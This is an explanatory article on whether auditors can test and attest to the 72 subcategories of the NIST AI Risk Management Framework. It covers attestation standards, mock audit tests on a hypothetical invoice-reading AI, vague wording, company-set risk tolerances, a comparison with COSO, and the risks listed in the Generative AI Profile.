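# Whether NIST AI Risk Management Framework subcategories can be tested by an auditor

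## The framework, its subcategories and what an auditor needs from them

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Its core is a list of 72 short statements, called subcategories. Each describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, for example that staff know who is responsible for what, that someone has tested the system under realistic conditions, or that a plan exists for switching it off.

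Any company can say it follows the AI RMF, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to examples of organisations that use it. A customer, insurer or regulator may reasonably want to know whether anyone outside the company could check that claim. A framework can give good advice and still be hard to check against. For example, two doctors certifying that a patient follows the advice "get enough sleep" could easily disagree. If the advice were "sleep at least seven hours a night", they would have little to disagree about except how to count the hours.

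### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the document that holds the outcomes, divides them into four functions and 19 categories.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The purpose, setting and possible impacts of an AI system | 5 | 18 |
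| Measure | Testing and monitoring the system, and checking the tests themselves | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and responding when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |

Every subcategory has a code. MEASURE 2.1, the first entry in the second category of Measure, reads: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) MAP 1.5 reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation says it will accept. MEASURE 2.5 is much more demanding and begins: "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." An auditor could settle MAP 1.5, at least on its face, by reading a document, but MEASURE 2.5 requires a judgement about the AI system itself.

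The amount of work in an audit also depends on how widely each function applies. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, Govern applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while organisations can apply Map, Measure and Manage to particular systems. On that reading, an assessor would test the 19 Govern outcomes once for the whole company and the other 53 again for each AI system. For a company with ten systems, the assessor would have about 549 separate judgements to make. Few organisations would want to pay for an audit of that size, and NIST does not expect them to.

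NIST is explicit that the framework is not a set of requirements. It announced version 1.0 as a "guidance document for voluntary use". In the framework's core, NIST writes that the actions under the functions "do not constitute a checklist". Users may carry out the functions in whatever order adds value once a governance structure exists. According to NIST, some organisations "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories", while others will have the capacity to apply them all. The Playbook, a companion resource of suggested actions, is also optional.

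NIST deliberately made the framework flexible so that a hospital, a bank and a ten-person start-up could all use it. As a result, a company working on all 72 subcategories can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF, and so can a company working on nine. An outsider has nothing definite to check until the company names the subcategories it means and the systems it has applied them to.

### What attestation involves

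Accountants have a well-developed practice, called attestation, for checking claims of this general kind, including non-financial ones. In an attestation, an independent practitioner reports a conclusion about a subject, measured against stated criteria.

Suppose a bank declares that it keeps a complete inventory of its AI systems and updates it every month. The inventory process is the subject matter, and "complete" and "every month" are the criteria. The evidence might include the inventory, its change history, and a sample of AI purchases from the accounts department's records, which the practitioner checks against the inventory to see whether anything is missing. The opinion is the practitioner's signed statement on whether the bank met the criteria.

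Two bodies set the rules for such work in the United States. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote a general attestation standard, AT section 101, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, still maintains a version of it, *Attest Engagements*. The AICPA has since replaced its own version with "AT-C" sections, which apply to reports dated from 1 May 2017 and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, are based on an international standard, ISAE 3000. The older text remains useful because it explains the reasoning about criteria in detail.

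That text does not rule out AI governance as a subject. The PCAOB's list of possible subject matter includes systems and processes, and behaviour such as corporate governance and compliance with laws. Specialists can supply the machine-learning knowledge, provided that the practitioner understands enough to set their objectives and judge whether they met them. The subject may be a condition on one date or over a period, and the choice matters a good deal if the developer updates the model every few weeks.

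Independence requirements are less flexible. The practitioner cannot take over the client's responsibility for the subject matter. A practitioner engaged solely to help an organisation improve its controls should not issue a report from that engagement giving assurance that the controls work. A consultant's review that compares a company's practices with the AI RMF and recommends improvements may be valuable, but it is not an attestation.

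Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. An examination gives reasonable assurance, the same level as an audit of financial statements. CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, describes it as gathering enough appropriate evidence to support an opinion on whether the subject matter accords with the criteria "in all material respects". A review gives limited assurance. The practitioner relies mainly on inquiries and analytical procedures, such as looking for inconsistent figures, and reaches a more modest conclusion about whether the subject matter needs any material changes to meet the criteria. In a third kind of engagement, agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner performs specified tests and reports the findings.

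A framework too loosely worded for an examination is also too loosely worded for a review. The PCAOB requires a practitioner to decline both if competent people using the same criteria could not arrive at materially similar evaluations. A review provides less assurance, so the practitioner needs less evidence, but the criteria must be just as clear.

### What makes criteria suitable

So a great deal hangs on the criteria. Under the PCAOB's text they must have four attributes, and Linford & Co, an audit firm, gives the same four for present-day engagements:

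- Relevance: the criteria bear on the subject matter.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurements, whether in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out no relevant factor that would alter the conclusion.

The AI RMF looks weakest on measurability. The PCAOB tells practitioners to decline an engagement when criteria are "so subjective or vague" that competent people cannot ordinarily obtain reasonably consistent results. In the same paragraph, it accepts that practitioners will sometimes reach different conclusions because the work takes professional judgement, and it expects a wider spread for soft information, such as forecasts, than for hard data. An AI outcome can therefore involve judgement and still pass, provided it is specific enough for competent practitioners to ordinarily reach reasonably consistent results.

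Completeness is a different problem, and it arises because NIST lets organizations choose which subcategories to apply. A company could select the twelve subcategories it already satisfies and ask an auditor for an opinion on those. That may be no problem if the opinion is only that the company meets those twelve. But if the opinion is that the company manages AI risk in line with the AI RMF, the sixty missing subcategories could well contain something that would change a reader's mind. The PCAOB leaves the choice of criteria to the client or the party responsible for the subject matter, so the temptation to choose selectively is real.

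The AI RMF arguably qualifies as suitable criteria because of how it was developed alone. Under the PCAOB's text, practitioners should ordinarily treat criteria as suitable when expert groups developed them through due process, including a period of public comment. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page describes 18 months of open development with more than 240 contributing organisations, and NIST published drafts for comment during that process.

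The argument has some weight but probably does not settle the matter. "Ordinarily" allows exceptions, and the practitioner still needs reason to believe that the subject can be evaluated against the criteria. Those 240 organisations were also helping to write guidance rather than a test. By contrast, AICPA's *Attest Engagements* gives as its example of suitable criteria the Trust Services criteria, which accountants on an AICPA assurance services committee developed with assurance reports in mind. Practitioners may use them for engagements on the security, availability or processing integrity of a system, or on the confidentiality or privacy of its data.

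Users of the report must also have access to the criteria. The AI RMF is free to download, but several subcategories refer to the organisation's own risk tolerance, which a company may keep in an internal policy. Without knowing that tolerance, a reader cannot tell what standard the company met. The practitioner can state the tolerance in the report or restrict the report to people who have access to the tolerance.

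The AICPA is revising its attestation standards, but the revision does not appear to change any of this. In February 2026 its Auditing Standards Board proposed changes to AT-C 105, which covers concepts common to all attestation engagements, and to the sections on examinations and reviews. If the board adopts the text, it will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). The journal's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) lists the main changes, which concern evidence, risk assessment and what to do when a practitioner cannot get the evidence needed. It lists no change to the four attributes.

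The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which sets auditing standards for government entities, did not raise such a change either in its comments on the draft. It did note that a footnote in AT-C 105 cites a requirement to restrict reports when only specified parties can see the criteria, but the cited paragraphs contain no such requirement. The mismatch needs fixing, but fixing it would not make the AI RMF any easier or harder to audit.

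### Three questions to keep apart

"Can an auditor test this?" turns out to bundle together three questions, and a subcategory can do well on one and badly on another.

A subcategory can be testable in three senses. First, a competent assessor with access to the company's records, staff and systems can reach a conclusion about it. Second, another assessor with the same evidence and criteria would reach the same conclusion, which is assessor consistency. Third, the same conclusion means the same thing at two different organisations, which is comparability.

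Assessors can agree that an organization meets MAP 1.5, on risk tolerances, without that result showing how much risk it accepts. Suppose one lender documents that it will accept one wrongful refusal in every thousand loan applications, and a rival documents one in fifty. An assessor can find both documents, and a colleague would presumably find them too, so both lenders pass. Yet the rival has accepted twenty times as much risk, and a customer who knows only that each "meets MAP 1.5" can't tell which lender is more careful.

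The difficulty with MEASURE 2.5 arises earlier, because assessors can disagree about what demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable. For a lending model, one assessor might accept good results on last year's applications, while another insists on a trial with live cases. Both could defend their conclusions. If assessors disagree in this way about a single company, comparing the results of two companies is of little use.

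Attestation standards cover the first two of these concerns but largely don't address comparability. The PCAOB says that several sets of suitable criteria can exist for one subject. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. Both could receive a clean opinion, which an auditor would find acceptable, but a buyer might find those opinions inadequate for choosing between the companies. This gap matters a lot for the AI RMF because much of the demand for checking comes from outsiders who want to make comparisons.

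### A framework under revision

NIST is also revising AI RMF 1.0, the text an auditor would test against, according to a notice on its framework page. The NIST summary cites as part of the reason the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which told the agency to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Diversity is the easiest of these to find in the core. The category GOVERN 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Under GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions, and under MAP 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should "reflect demographic diversity". Climate takes more interpretation because none of the 72 subcategories mentions it by name. The most likely candidate is MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models, though MAP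 1.1 also mentions impacts on the planet. No subcategory contains the word "misinformation".

Even small deletions could cause confusion. GOVERN 3.2 is in the diversity category but concerns roles in human oversight of AI systems, so NIST would have to move it or reword the category to fit it. If NIST removes MEASURE 2.12 and renumbers the subcategories after it, the new MEASURE 2.12 would be the current 2.13, which is about whether a company's testing methods are effective. An audit report that cited "MEASURE 2.12" without a version would then point some readers to the wrong outcome.

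No public draft of the revision appears to exist as of early December 2026, although some websites have announced new versions. GRC AI Hub's *NIST AI RMF*, an anonymous page, advertises an "AI RMF 2.0 draft" open for comment until mid-2025. AI Brief (2026), also anonymous, reported in May 2026 that NIST had released an "AI RMF 1.1" containing a generative AI profile. NIST's own pages contradict both. The NIST framework page still presents 1.0 as the version under revision, and it dates the Generative AI Profile, a companion document with suggested actions for that technology, to 26 July 2024. The newer item on that page is a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

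The framework's title may change too. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST modified its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day, and the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. But on 9 November NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems as an "SI Report", numbered in a series called SP 2400. The next version of the framework could easily have a new name and number as well as new wording.

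The auditor's report should identify the criteria as AI RMF 1.0, published in January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. It should also quote the full wording of each subcategory tested, along with its code, so that a reader in 2028 can still work out what the company passed.

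## What the wording of the 72 subcategories lets an auditor test

The 72 subcategories differ in the kind of evidence an auditor would need. MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.5 are near opposite ends of the range, and most of the others fall between them.

### Sorting the outcomes by what an auditor has to establish

The subcategories fall into four rough groups:

- Records: a document, a decision or a one-off analysis exists. Examples are MEASURE 2.1, on the details of testing, and MAP 1.5, on risk tolerances.
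- Processes: people do something repeatedly, or whenever an event calls for it. Examples are GOVERN 1.7, on retiring AI systems, and MANAGE 4.3, on handling incidents.
- Understanding and culture: people know something, or habitually think in a certain way. Examples are GOVERN 2.1, on whether staff are clear about their roles, and GOVERN 4.1, on a "safety-first mindset".
- System properties: the AI system itself performs in a certain way. Examples are MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, and MEASURE 2.6, on safety.

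Many subcategories have parts that belong in different groups. Suppose each one goes into the hardest group that any part of it reaches, with records as the easiest and system properties as the hardest. On one reading, the list in NIST's core then divides like this:

| Group | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | None | 1.4, 1.5, 2.1–2.3, 3.1–3.3, 4.2, 5.1 | 1.1, 2.1, 2.7, 2.8, 2.10–2.13, 3.2, 4.3 | 1.1–1.4, 2.1 | 25 |
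| Processes | All except 1.1, 2.1 and 4.1 | 1.2, 3.4, 3.5, 4.1, 5.2 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.2, 2.4, 3.1, 3.3, 4.1, 4.2 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1–4.3 | 36 |
| Understanding and culture | 1.1, 2.1, 4.1 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | None | 2.4 | 7 |
| System properties | None | None | 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.9 | None | 4 |

Other readers would get somewhat different numbers. In eight of the 25 records, the outcome is that someone has examined, evaluated or assessed something and documented it. A reader who counts evaluation as a process would move those eight to the processes, leaving 17 records and 44 processes. GOVERN 4.1 is also hard to classify. Read literally, it covers policies and practices "in place to foster" a mindset, so a company might satisfy it with a policy even if nobody has adopted the mindset. That reading is possible, though it doesn't seem to be what NIST wanted.

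The system-property group is small partly because of how NIST worded the outcomes on security, privacy and fairness. A company meets MEASURE 2.11 if it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, even if the results are terrible. The same is true of security in MEASURE 2.7 and privacy in MEASURE 2.10. By contrast, under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 a company has to demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe. A buyer could easily but wrongly take "meets MEASURE 2.7" to mean that a product is secure.

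Documentation is part of 37 of the 72 outcomes: three in Govern, 15 each in Map and Measure, and four in Manage. (MANAGE 1.2 also contains the word "documented", but only to describe the risks that a company should prioritise.) The framework is less of a paperwork exercise than that count suggests, because only 19 of the 37 are in the records group. In the other 18, the company also has to run a process, make people understand it or show that the system performs. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, does not mention documentation.

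Subcategories that combine several outcomes are hard to grade when a company achieves only some of them. GOVERN 1.1 calls for a company to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI. If its lawyers keep an excellent register of those laws that the product managers have never opened, the company has documented the requirements, but whether it "understands" them depends on whose understanding counts. MEASURE 2.6 has five parts: regular evaluation for safety risks, a demonstration that the system is safe, residual risk within the company's tolerance, an ability to fail safely, and metrics that cover matters such as response times. NIST does not explain how to grade a company that achieves four of the five.

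One way to handle partial success is to score by degree. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) turns the framework into a questionnaire for scoring an organisation's maturity, with 60 statements under nine topics. Evaluators can score every statement or, as many practitioners preferred, only the topics, giving a topic a higher score when the organisation covers more of its statements. But a middling score on a topic doesn't show which part is missing. An auditor giving an opinion would do better to split MEASURE 2.6 into its five parts and report on each.

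### Four mock tests

A hypothetical company sells software that uses AI to find the amount due on a scanned invoice and passes that amount to the customer's payment system. An auditor could apply one subcategory from each group to this example.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of a listed company's internal control over financial reporting, ranks tests by the strength of the evidence they produce. From weakest to strongest, an auditor can ask people, watch them work, inspect documents, or re-perform the control. Asking people is not enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective. The ranking applies just as well to AI controls.

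MEASURE 2.1, on documenting test sets, metrics and tools, is the easiest to test. The auditor picks perhaps twenty test runs from the company's log and looks for the records of each. Interviews with the engineers may reveal runs missing from the log. The auditor also re-performs one old test, repeating it from its documentation to check whether the score is the same. A run with no records, or a test set that someone has since overwritten, would be an exception, meaning a case where the company did not do what it should have.

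The wording doesn't specify how detailed the records must be. A full list of software versions and settings would fit NIST's phrase "details about the tools", but so, arguably, would a single line naming a script. Two auditors would seldom disagree about whether a record exists, but they might well disagree about whether it is detailed enough. The subcategory also doesn't cover the quality of the tests, so the company could test its software only on crisp, typed invoices, document that accurately and pass.

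For MANAGE 4.3, the auditor needs the company's incident procedure, its incident log and a source outside the log, such as customer complaints. The auditor can then adapt what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough, which follows one transaction through the company's processes, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning them at the important steps. Here the auditor would follow an incident instead. If a customer complained that the software had read $1,900 as $19,000, the auditor would trace that complaint through the investigation, the repair and the notice to other customers. Interviews with the support team and the incident manager would show whether they understand the procedure, and the auditor could reclassify a few past complaints to check the classifications in the log. Exceptions would include a complaint that never reached the log or a notice that nobody sent. One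 exception would not necessarily mean that the control had failed, because under *AS 2201* a control can be effective without working perfectly every time.

The word "errors" is the problem here. If the software reads 98% of invoices correctly, it makes about 20 errors per thousand. NIST presumably did not intend the company to notify affected communities about each one, but it sets no minimum size for errors and no deadline for telling anyone. The company's own procedure may set both, for example by requiring notice within five days for any mistake above $1,000. The auditor can test compliance with that procedure quite firmly, but a rival with a threshold of $100,000 and a deadline of thirty days could pass the same subcategory.

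GOVERN 1.7 covers retiring AI systems, which a young company may never have done. *AS 2201* separates a control's design (would it work if people followed it?) from its operation (do they follow it?). An auditor could examine the design of such a company's retirement process but would have no cases in which to check its operation. The company would probably still pass, because NIST asks only that processes be "in place".

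For GOVERN 2.1, the auditor would compare the company's written responsibilities with what its employees believe them to be. The auditor could interview thirty people separately and ask each who may take the invoice reader offline on a Saturday night. The closest equivalent to re-performance is an exercise in which staff respond to a simulated emergency. If two managers each think the decision is theirs, that is clearly an exception. If 26 of the thirty people name the right person, the result is harder to judge, because NIST's phrase "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization" sets no pass mark. It is also unclear whether a payroll clerk's confusion matters as much as an engineer's.

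GOVERN 4.1 is even harder to test. An auditor could check whether anyone has ever delayed a launch over a safety concern, and what happened to the employee who raised it. This evidence is useful, but it is difficult to say how much of it would establish a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset".

To test MEASURE 2.5, an auditor has to examine the software itself for validity and reliability. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) takes its definitions from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Both definitions depend on the company having set requirements.

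If the company has written that the software must find the right amount on 98% of the invoices its customers send, the auditor can test this by re-performance. The auditor would interview the product's designers about which invoices customers send, draw a fresh sample large enough to establish the rate statistically, have two people type in the amounts by hand, and compare their entries with the software's. A result well below 98% would be an exception. Accuracy that is good on average but far lower on handwritten invoices might also be one.

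Without a written requirement, the auditor has nothing to compare the results with. MAP 1.6 covers system requirements, but it is one of only three Map outcomes that do not include documentation. NIST adds that people should use judgement in choosing metrics and "precise threshold values". Taken literally, "without failure" would rule out practically every machine-learning system on the market. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), terms such as reliability and failure can also have different meanings in engineering, legal and organisational work. An engineer might count every misread invoice as a failure, while a lawyer might count only the ones that breach a contract.

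Here is how the four subcategories do against the attributes of suitable criteria, again on one reading:

| Subcategory | Relevance | Objectivity | Measurability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.1, test records | Good | Good | Good on whether records exist, weaker on how detailed they should be | Good for a conclusion about records, poor for one about test quality |
| MANAGE 4.3, incidents | Good | Fair: the company decides what counts as an incident | Fair, and good once a written procedure sets limits and deadlines | Fair: no severity levels |
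| GOVERN 2.1, clear roles | Good | Good | Fair at best: no pass mark for "clear" | Fair: an employee may know a role and lack the authority to perform it |
| MEASURE 2.5, valid and reliable | Good | Fair: the company writes the requirements | Poor without a metric and a threshold | Poor: an average can hide the failures that matter most |

All four subcategories are relevant, but they become less measurable as the auditor moves from checking documents to testing the AI system. Only MEASURE 2.5 looks likely to fall short of the PCAOB's standard as written, and a company can fix that by writing good requirements.

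*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives a harsher assessment of the framework as a whole, rating the AI RMF "High" on assessor dependence, meaning sensitivity to subjective interpretation. That rating fits the mock tests on system properties better than those on records. It appears in a table comparing the AI RMF with the paper's proposed alternative, and it reflects the researchers' judgement, not a measurement of how often assessors disagree.

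### Words with no fixed meaning

"Regular" or "regularly" appears in nine subcategories, none of which gives an interval. They cover activities such as evaluating systems for safety, tracking new risks and monitoring pre-trained models. Checks made every year or every five years would both be regular, but if a developer updates its model every two weeks, either schedule would leave most versions unexamined.

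GOVERN 1.5 avoids this problem by having the company plan periodic reviews of its risk management, "including determining the frequency". NIST doesn't set the frequency, but an auditor can find out what the company chose and check whether it kept to the schedule. NIST could have worded the other nine in the same way. The questionnaire in *Evolving AI Risk Management* includes the statement that a company will "regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues". MEASURE 2.11, the closest NIST subcategory, does not contain "regularly", so in this one respect the questionnaire is harder to test than the original.

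The phrase "relevant AI actors" poses a similar problem and also appears in nine subcategories. For the invoice reader, it might mean only the customers' accounts departments, or it might also include the small suppliers waiting for payment. MAP 2.2 calls for "sufficient information", MEASURE 1.1 for risks to be "properly documented", and MEASURE 1.3 for experts and communities to be consulted "as necessary". In each case, one assessor could reasonably accept evidence that another would reject.

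The words "appropriate" and "effectively" appear mostly in category headings, so an auditor who tests only the subcategories can largely avoid them. That would leave part of GOVERN 1 untested, however. Its heading describes policies and practices that are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively", but none of its seven subcategories is about whether they work effectively. A company could therefore meet all seven, and an auditor still couldn't say whether it meets GOVERN 1.

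An auditor and client can settle much of this before the work starts. They might agree that "regularly" means once a quarter and that "relevant AI actors" means paying customers, and then state those definitions in the report. This is allowed because the client can choose the criteria. However, under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, some criteria are suitable only for people who helped to set them or who can be presumed to understand them, and the practitioner must then restrict the report to those people. That restriction could apply to definitions that a company negotiated with one large customer. Even if the report is public, another company may have defined "regularly" as once a year, which would make the two reports hard to compare.

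### When the company sets its own pass mark

Five subcategories refer directly to the organisation's risk tolerance: GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5, MAP 3.2, MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 2.6. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow their sector's existing rules, or define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves if there are none.

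Part of MEASURE 2.6 compares an AI system's residual risk with the company's risk tolerance. Suppose that Company A and Company B use the same AI system for the same job, and that it fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses. If Company A tolerates one such failure in 500 uses and Company B tolerates one in 5,000, Company A passes this part and Company B fails it.

Two competent assessors could agree on both verdicts, since all they have to do is compare two numbers. But the verdicts say nothing about which company is safer, because the system and its failure rate are identical. It gets worse if Company B then spends a year improving its system:

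| | Company A | Company B | Company B after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million uses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Failures tolerated per million uses | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Residual risk within tolerance? | Yes | No | No |

Company B now has a quarter of Company A's failures and still does not pass. It could pass with much less effort by copying Company A's tolerance. MAP 1.5 would not prevent this, since it only involves determining and documenting the tolerance, and NIST expects tolerances to change over time. An auditor might object that the new figure isn't "reasonable", but that word is in NIST's explanatory text, not in MAP 1.5 or MEASURE 2.6.

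The companies may have good reasons for their different tolerances. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and a failure rate measures only the likelihood. If Company B used the system for frailer patients or larger sums of money, a stricter limit would make sense. Publishing the measured rate and the tolerance would help outsiders a great deal, but the verdict would add little once they could compare the numbers.

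The assessors might not agree after all, because MEASURE 2.6 also calls for demonstrating that the system is safe. NIST defines safety as meaning that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The definition doesn't include a tolerance. One assessor might read the two parts of MEASURE 2.6 together and treat a system within tolerance as safe, while another might conclude that a system with one dangerous failure in 1,000 doesn't meet the definition, and fail both companies.

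A high risk tolerance also makes other outcomes easier to meet. The tolerance determines how much risk management the company must do under GOVERN 1.3, and it affects how many outside experts and communities, if any, the company must consult under MEASURE 1.3. Four more subcategories similarly depend on the company's own priorities. GOVERN 1.4 and 1.6 refer to "organizational risk priorities", and GOVERN 6.2 and MANAGE 1.3 apply to risks that somebody has "deemed" high.

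The company also partly controls the scope of the testing. Eight of the Measure outcomes, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness, contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". A company that overlooked privacy while mapping its risks would have very little to examine under MEASURE 2.10. An auditor who tested only the Measure outcomes would see answers that looked complete and might never notice that the mapping had left out privacy.

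### Why auditors can give opinions on COSO

A serious objection to this is that auditors already give opinions against criteria that are just as general. The best-known example is the internal control framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five private-sector organisations that includes the AICPA. The framework describes how a company should keep its operations, reporting and compliance under control. The 2013 version has 17 principles across five components, as the Journal of Accountancy reported when it came out.

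Some of the COSO principles are worded much like AI RMF subcategories. The first, according to COSO (2013), is that the organisation "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". The third involves "appropriate authorities and responsibilities". The seventeenth, which Treasury & Risk's *Internal Controls in 2013* (2013) reprinted, is about communicating deficiencies "in a timely manner" and "as appropriate". Yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided that the COSO framework "satisfies our criteria" for a company's annual evaluation of its internal controls, in a rule that InsuranceNewsNet's *COSO's Internal Control Integrated Framework* quotes. Auditors also assess culture. *AS 2201* requires them to assess whether sound integrity and ethical values "are developed and understood", and it accepts that there may be no documentary evidence of management's philosophy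 and operating style. GOVERN 4.1 is not obviously vaguer than this requirement.

So general wording alone can't disqualify the AI RMF. What COSO has, and the AI RMF mostly lacks, is a good deal of machinery around the wording:

| Support for the auditor | COSO framework | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed guidance | "Points of focus" under each principle | An optional Playbook of suggested actions |
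| Scope | All 17 principles normally apply | Users may choose among subcategories |
| A rule for combining results | One major deficiency makes the whole system ineffective | None |
| A dedicated auditing standard | *AS 2201*, for financial reporting | None; general attestation standards apply |
| A definition of a serious failure | Material weakness, for financial reporting | None |
| Oversight of the auditors | PCAOB inspections and enforcement, for listed companies' audits | None specific to the framework |

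COSO's points of focus probably matter less than one might expect. They describe important characteristics of each principle, but management does not have to assess them separately and may decide that some are unsuitable. During the 2013 revision, COSO deliberately removed a presumption that they must be in place. If auditors can work with optional guidance under COSO, it is not a decisive weakness that NIST's Playbook is optional.

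Scope makes more difference, because COSO presumes that its principles are relevant to every organisation, with rare exceptions, so a company can't simply leave out the awkward ones. COSO also sets a rule for combining results, under which a major deficiency in one principle means that its component is not "present and functioning" and that the system as a whole is not effective. A company using the AI RMF might meet 71 subcategories and fail MEASURE 2.6, and the framework gives an auditor no rule for deciding whether the overall result is nearly perfect or a serious failure.

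*AS 2201* connects its principles to a specific danger, that a material misstatement will get past a company's controls. A material weakness is a flaw in those controls, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility of this happening. If there is even one, the auditor cannot call the controls effective. The standard lists warning signs, such as fraud by senior management or a material misstatement that the controls would have missed. The PCAOB's earlier standard also had appendices with examples of material weaknesses and of how much testing to do.

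The analogy looks weakest here. An auditor working with COSO can ask whether a lack of "commitment to integrity" might let a serious error into the accounts, rather than measure that commitment in the abstract. Similarly, "timely" means soon enough to catch the error before it damages the financial statements. The auditor, not the company, decides what is material, and *AS 2201* adds a test of what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Under MEASURE 2.6, the company sets the equivalent limit itself. NIST has also not defined an AI equivalent of a misstated account. In 2023 it listed ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems" as future work.

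COSO also gives weaker support for testing the subcategories than its defenders need. An auditor using *AS 2201* aims for one opinion on internal control over financial reporting as a whole and does not have to gather enough evidence for an opinion on each individual control. That supports the idea of a single opinion on a company's AI risk management, if someone developed the means to produce one. It does not show that an auditor could give a separate opinion on each COSO principle, let alone on each of the 72 subcategories.

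The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them, as in a case against a small Michigan firm that Going Concern, an accounting news site, reported in January 2026. Enforcement gives auditors a reason to document their judgements and not to approve a client without proper scrutiny, though it cannot make vague criteria precise. An accounting firm that attested to an AI RMF claim would still have to follow professional standards, while a consultancy selling an "AI RMF assessment" might have none to follow.

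### The case for leaving the wording general

The loose wording has a purpose. NIST's *Attributes of the AI RMF* lists the framework's original aims, which include being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and applying to any AI technology. A limit of one failure in 1,000 might be too strict for an invoice reader and dangerously lax for a surgical robot. A standard for fairness is even harder to set in advance because, as NIST notes, perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application.

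When the framework came out, Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, said that "in practical terms, it doesn't mean very much", according to VentureBeat's *NIST releases new AI risk management framework for trustworthy AI*. That is too harsh for a guidance document, because a company can learn plenty from a list of things to think about, but it is a fairer complaint if someone wants to use the document as a test. General wording also does little to further two of NIST's own aims, which were to offer metrics for AI risk and to help organisations communicate about risk with one another and with customers.

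The conflict extends beyond NIST. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, says an audit process has to balance demands that include consistency, comparability, and enough flexibility to keep pace with the technology. It also notes that there is no "universally accepted or sufficiently granular" set of audit criteria for the most advanced systems, so NIST almost certainly had none to copy in 2023.

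A framework can stay general and still give an auditor something to check. Under GOVERN 1.5, for example, each organisation chooses its own review frequency. MEASURE 2.5 could have had each organisation write down its metric, its threshold and its reasons for both before testing began. A surgical robot and an invoice reader would rightly have very different thresholds, and an auditor could check either one. Companies can already do this themselves by turning the framework's outcomes into control objectives. The thresholds would still differ between companies, so a buyer would have to read them.

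## Whether the Generative AI Profile and the Playbook supply test procedures

A company that wants to make the 72 outcomes more specific can start with two collections of suggested actions published by NIST, the Generative AI Profile and the AI RMF Playbook, both organised by subcategory. An auditor would hope to find test procedures in them that specify what to examine, how many examples to take, how often to repeat the test, and what result counts as a pass.

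### What is in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) covers AI that generates text, images, audio and other content. It defines 12 risks that such AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
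| Confabulation | Confident but false output, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it |
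| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of falsehoods |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted |

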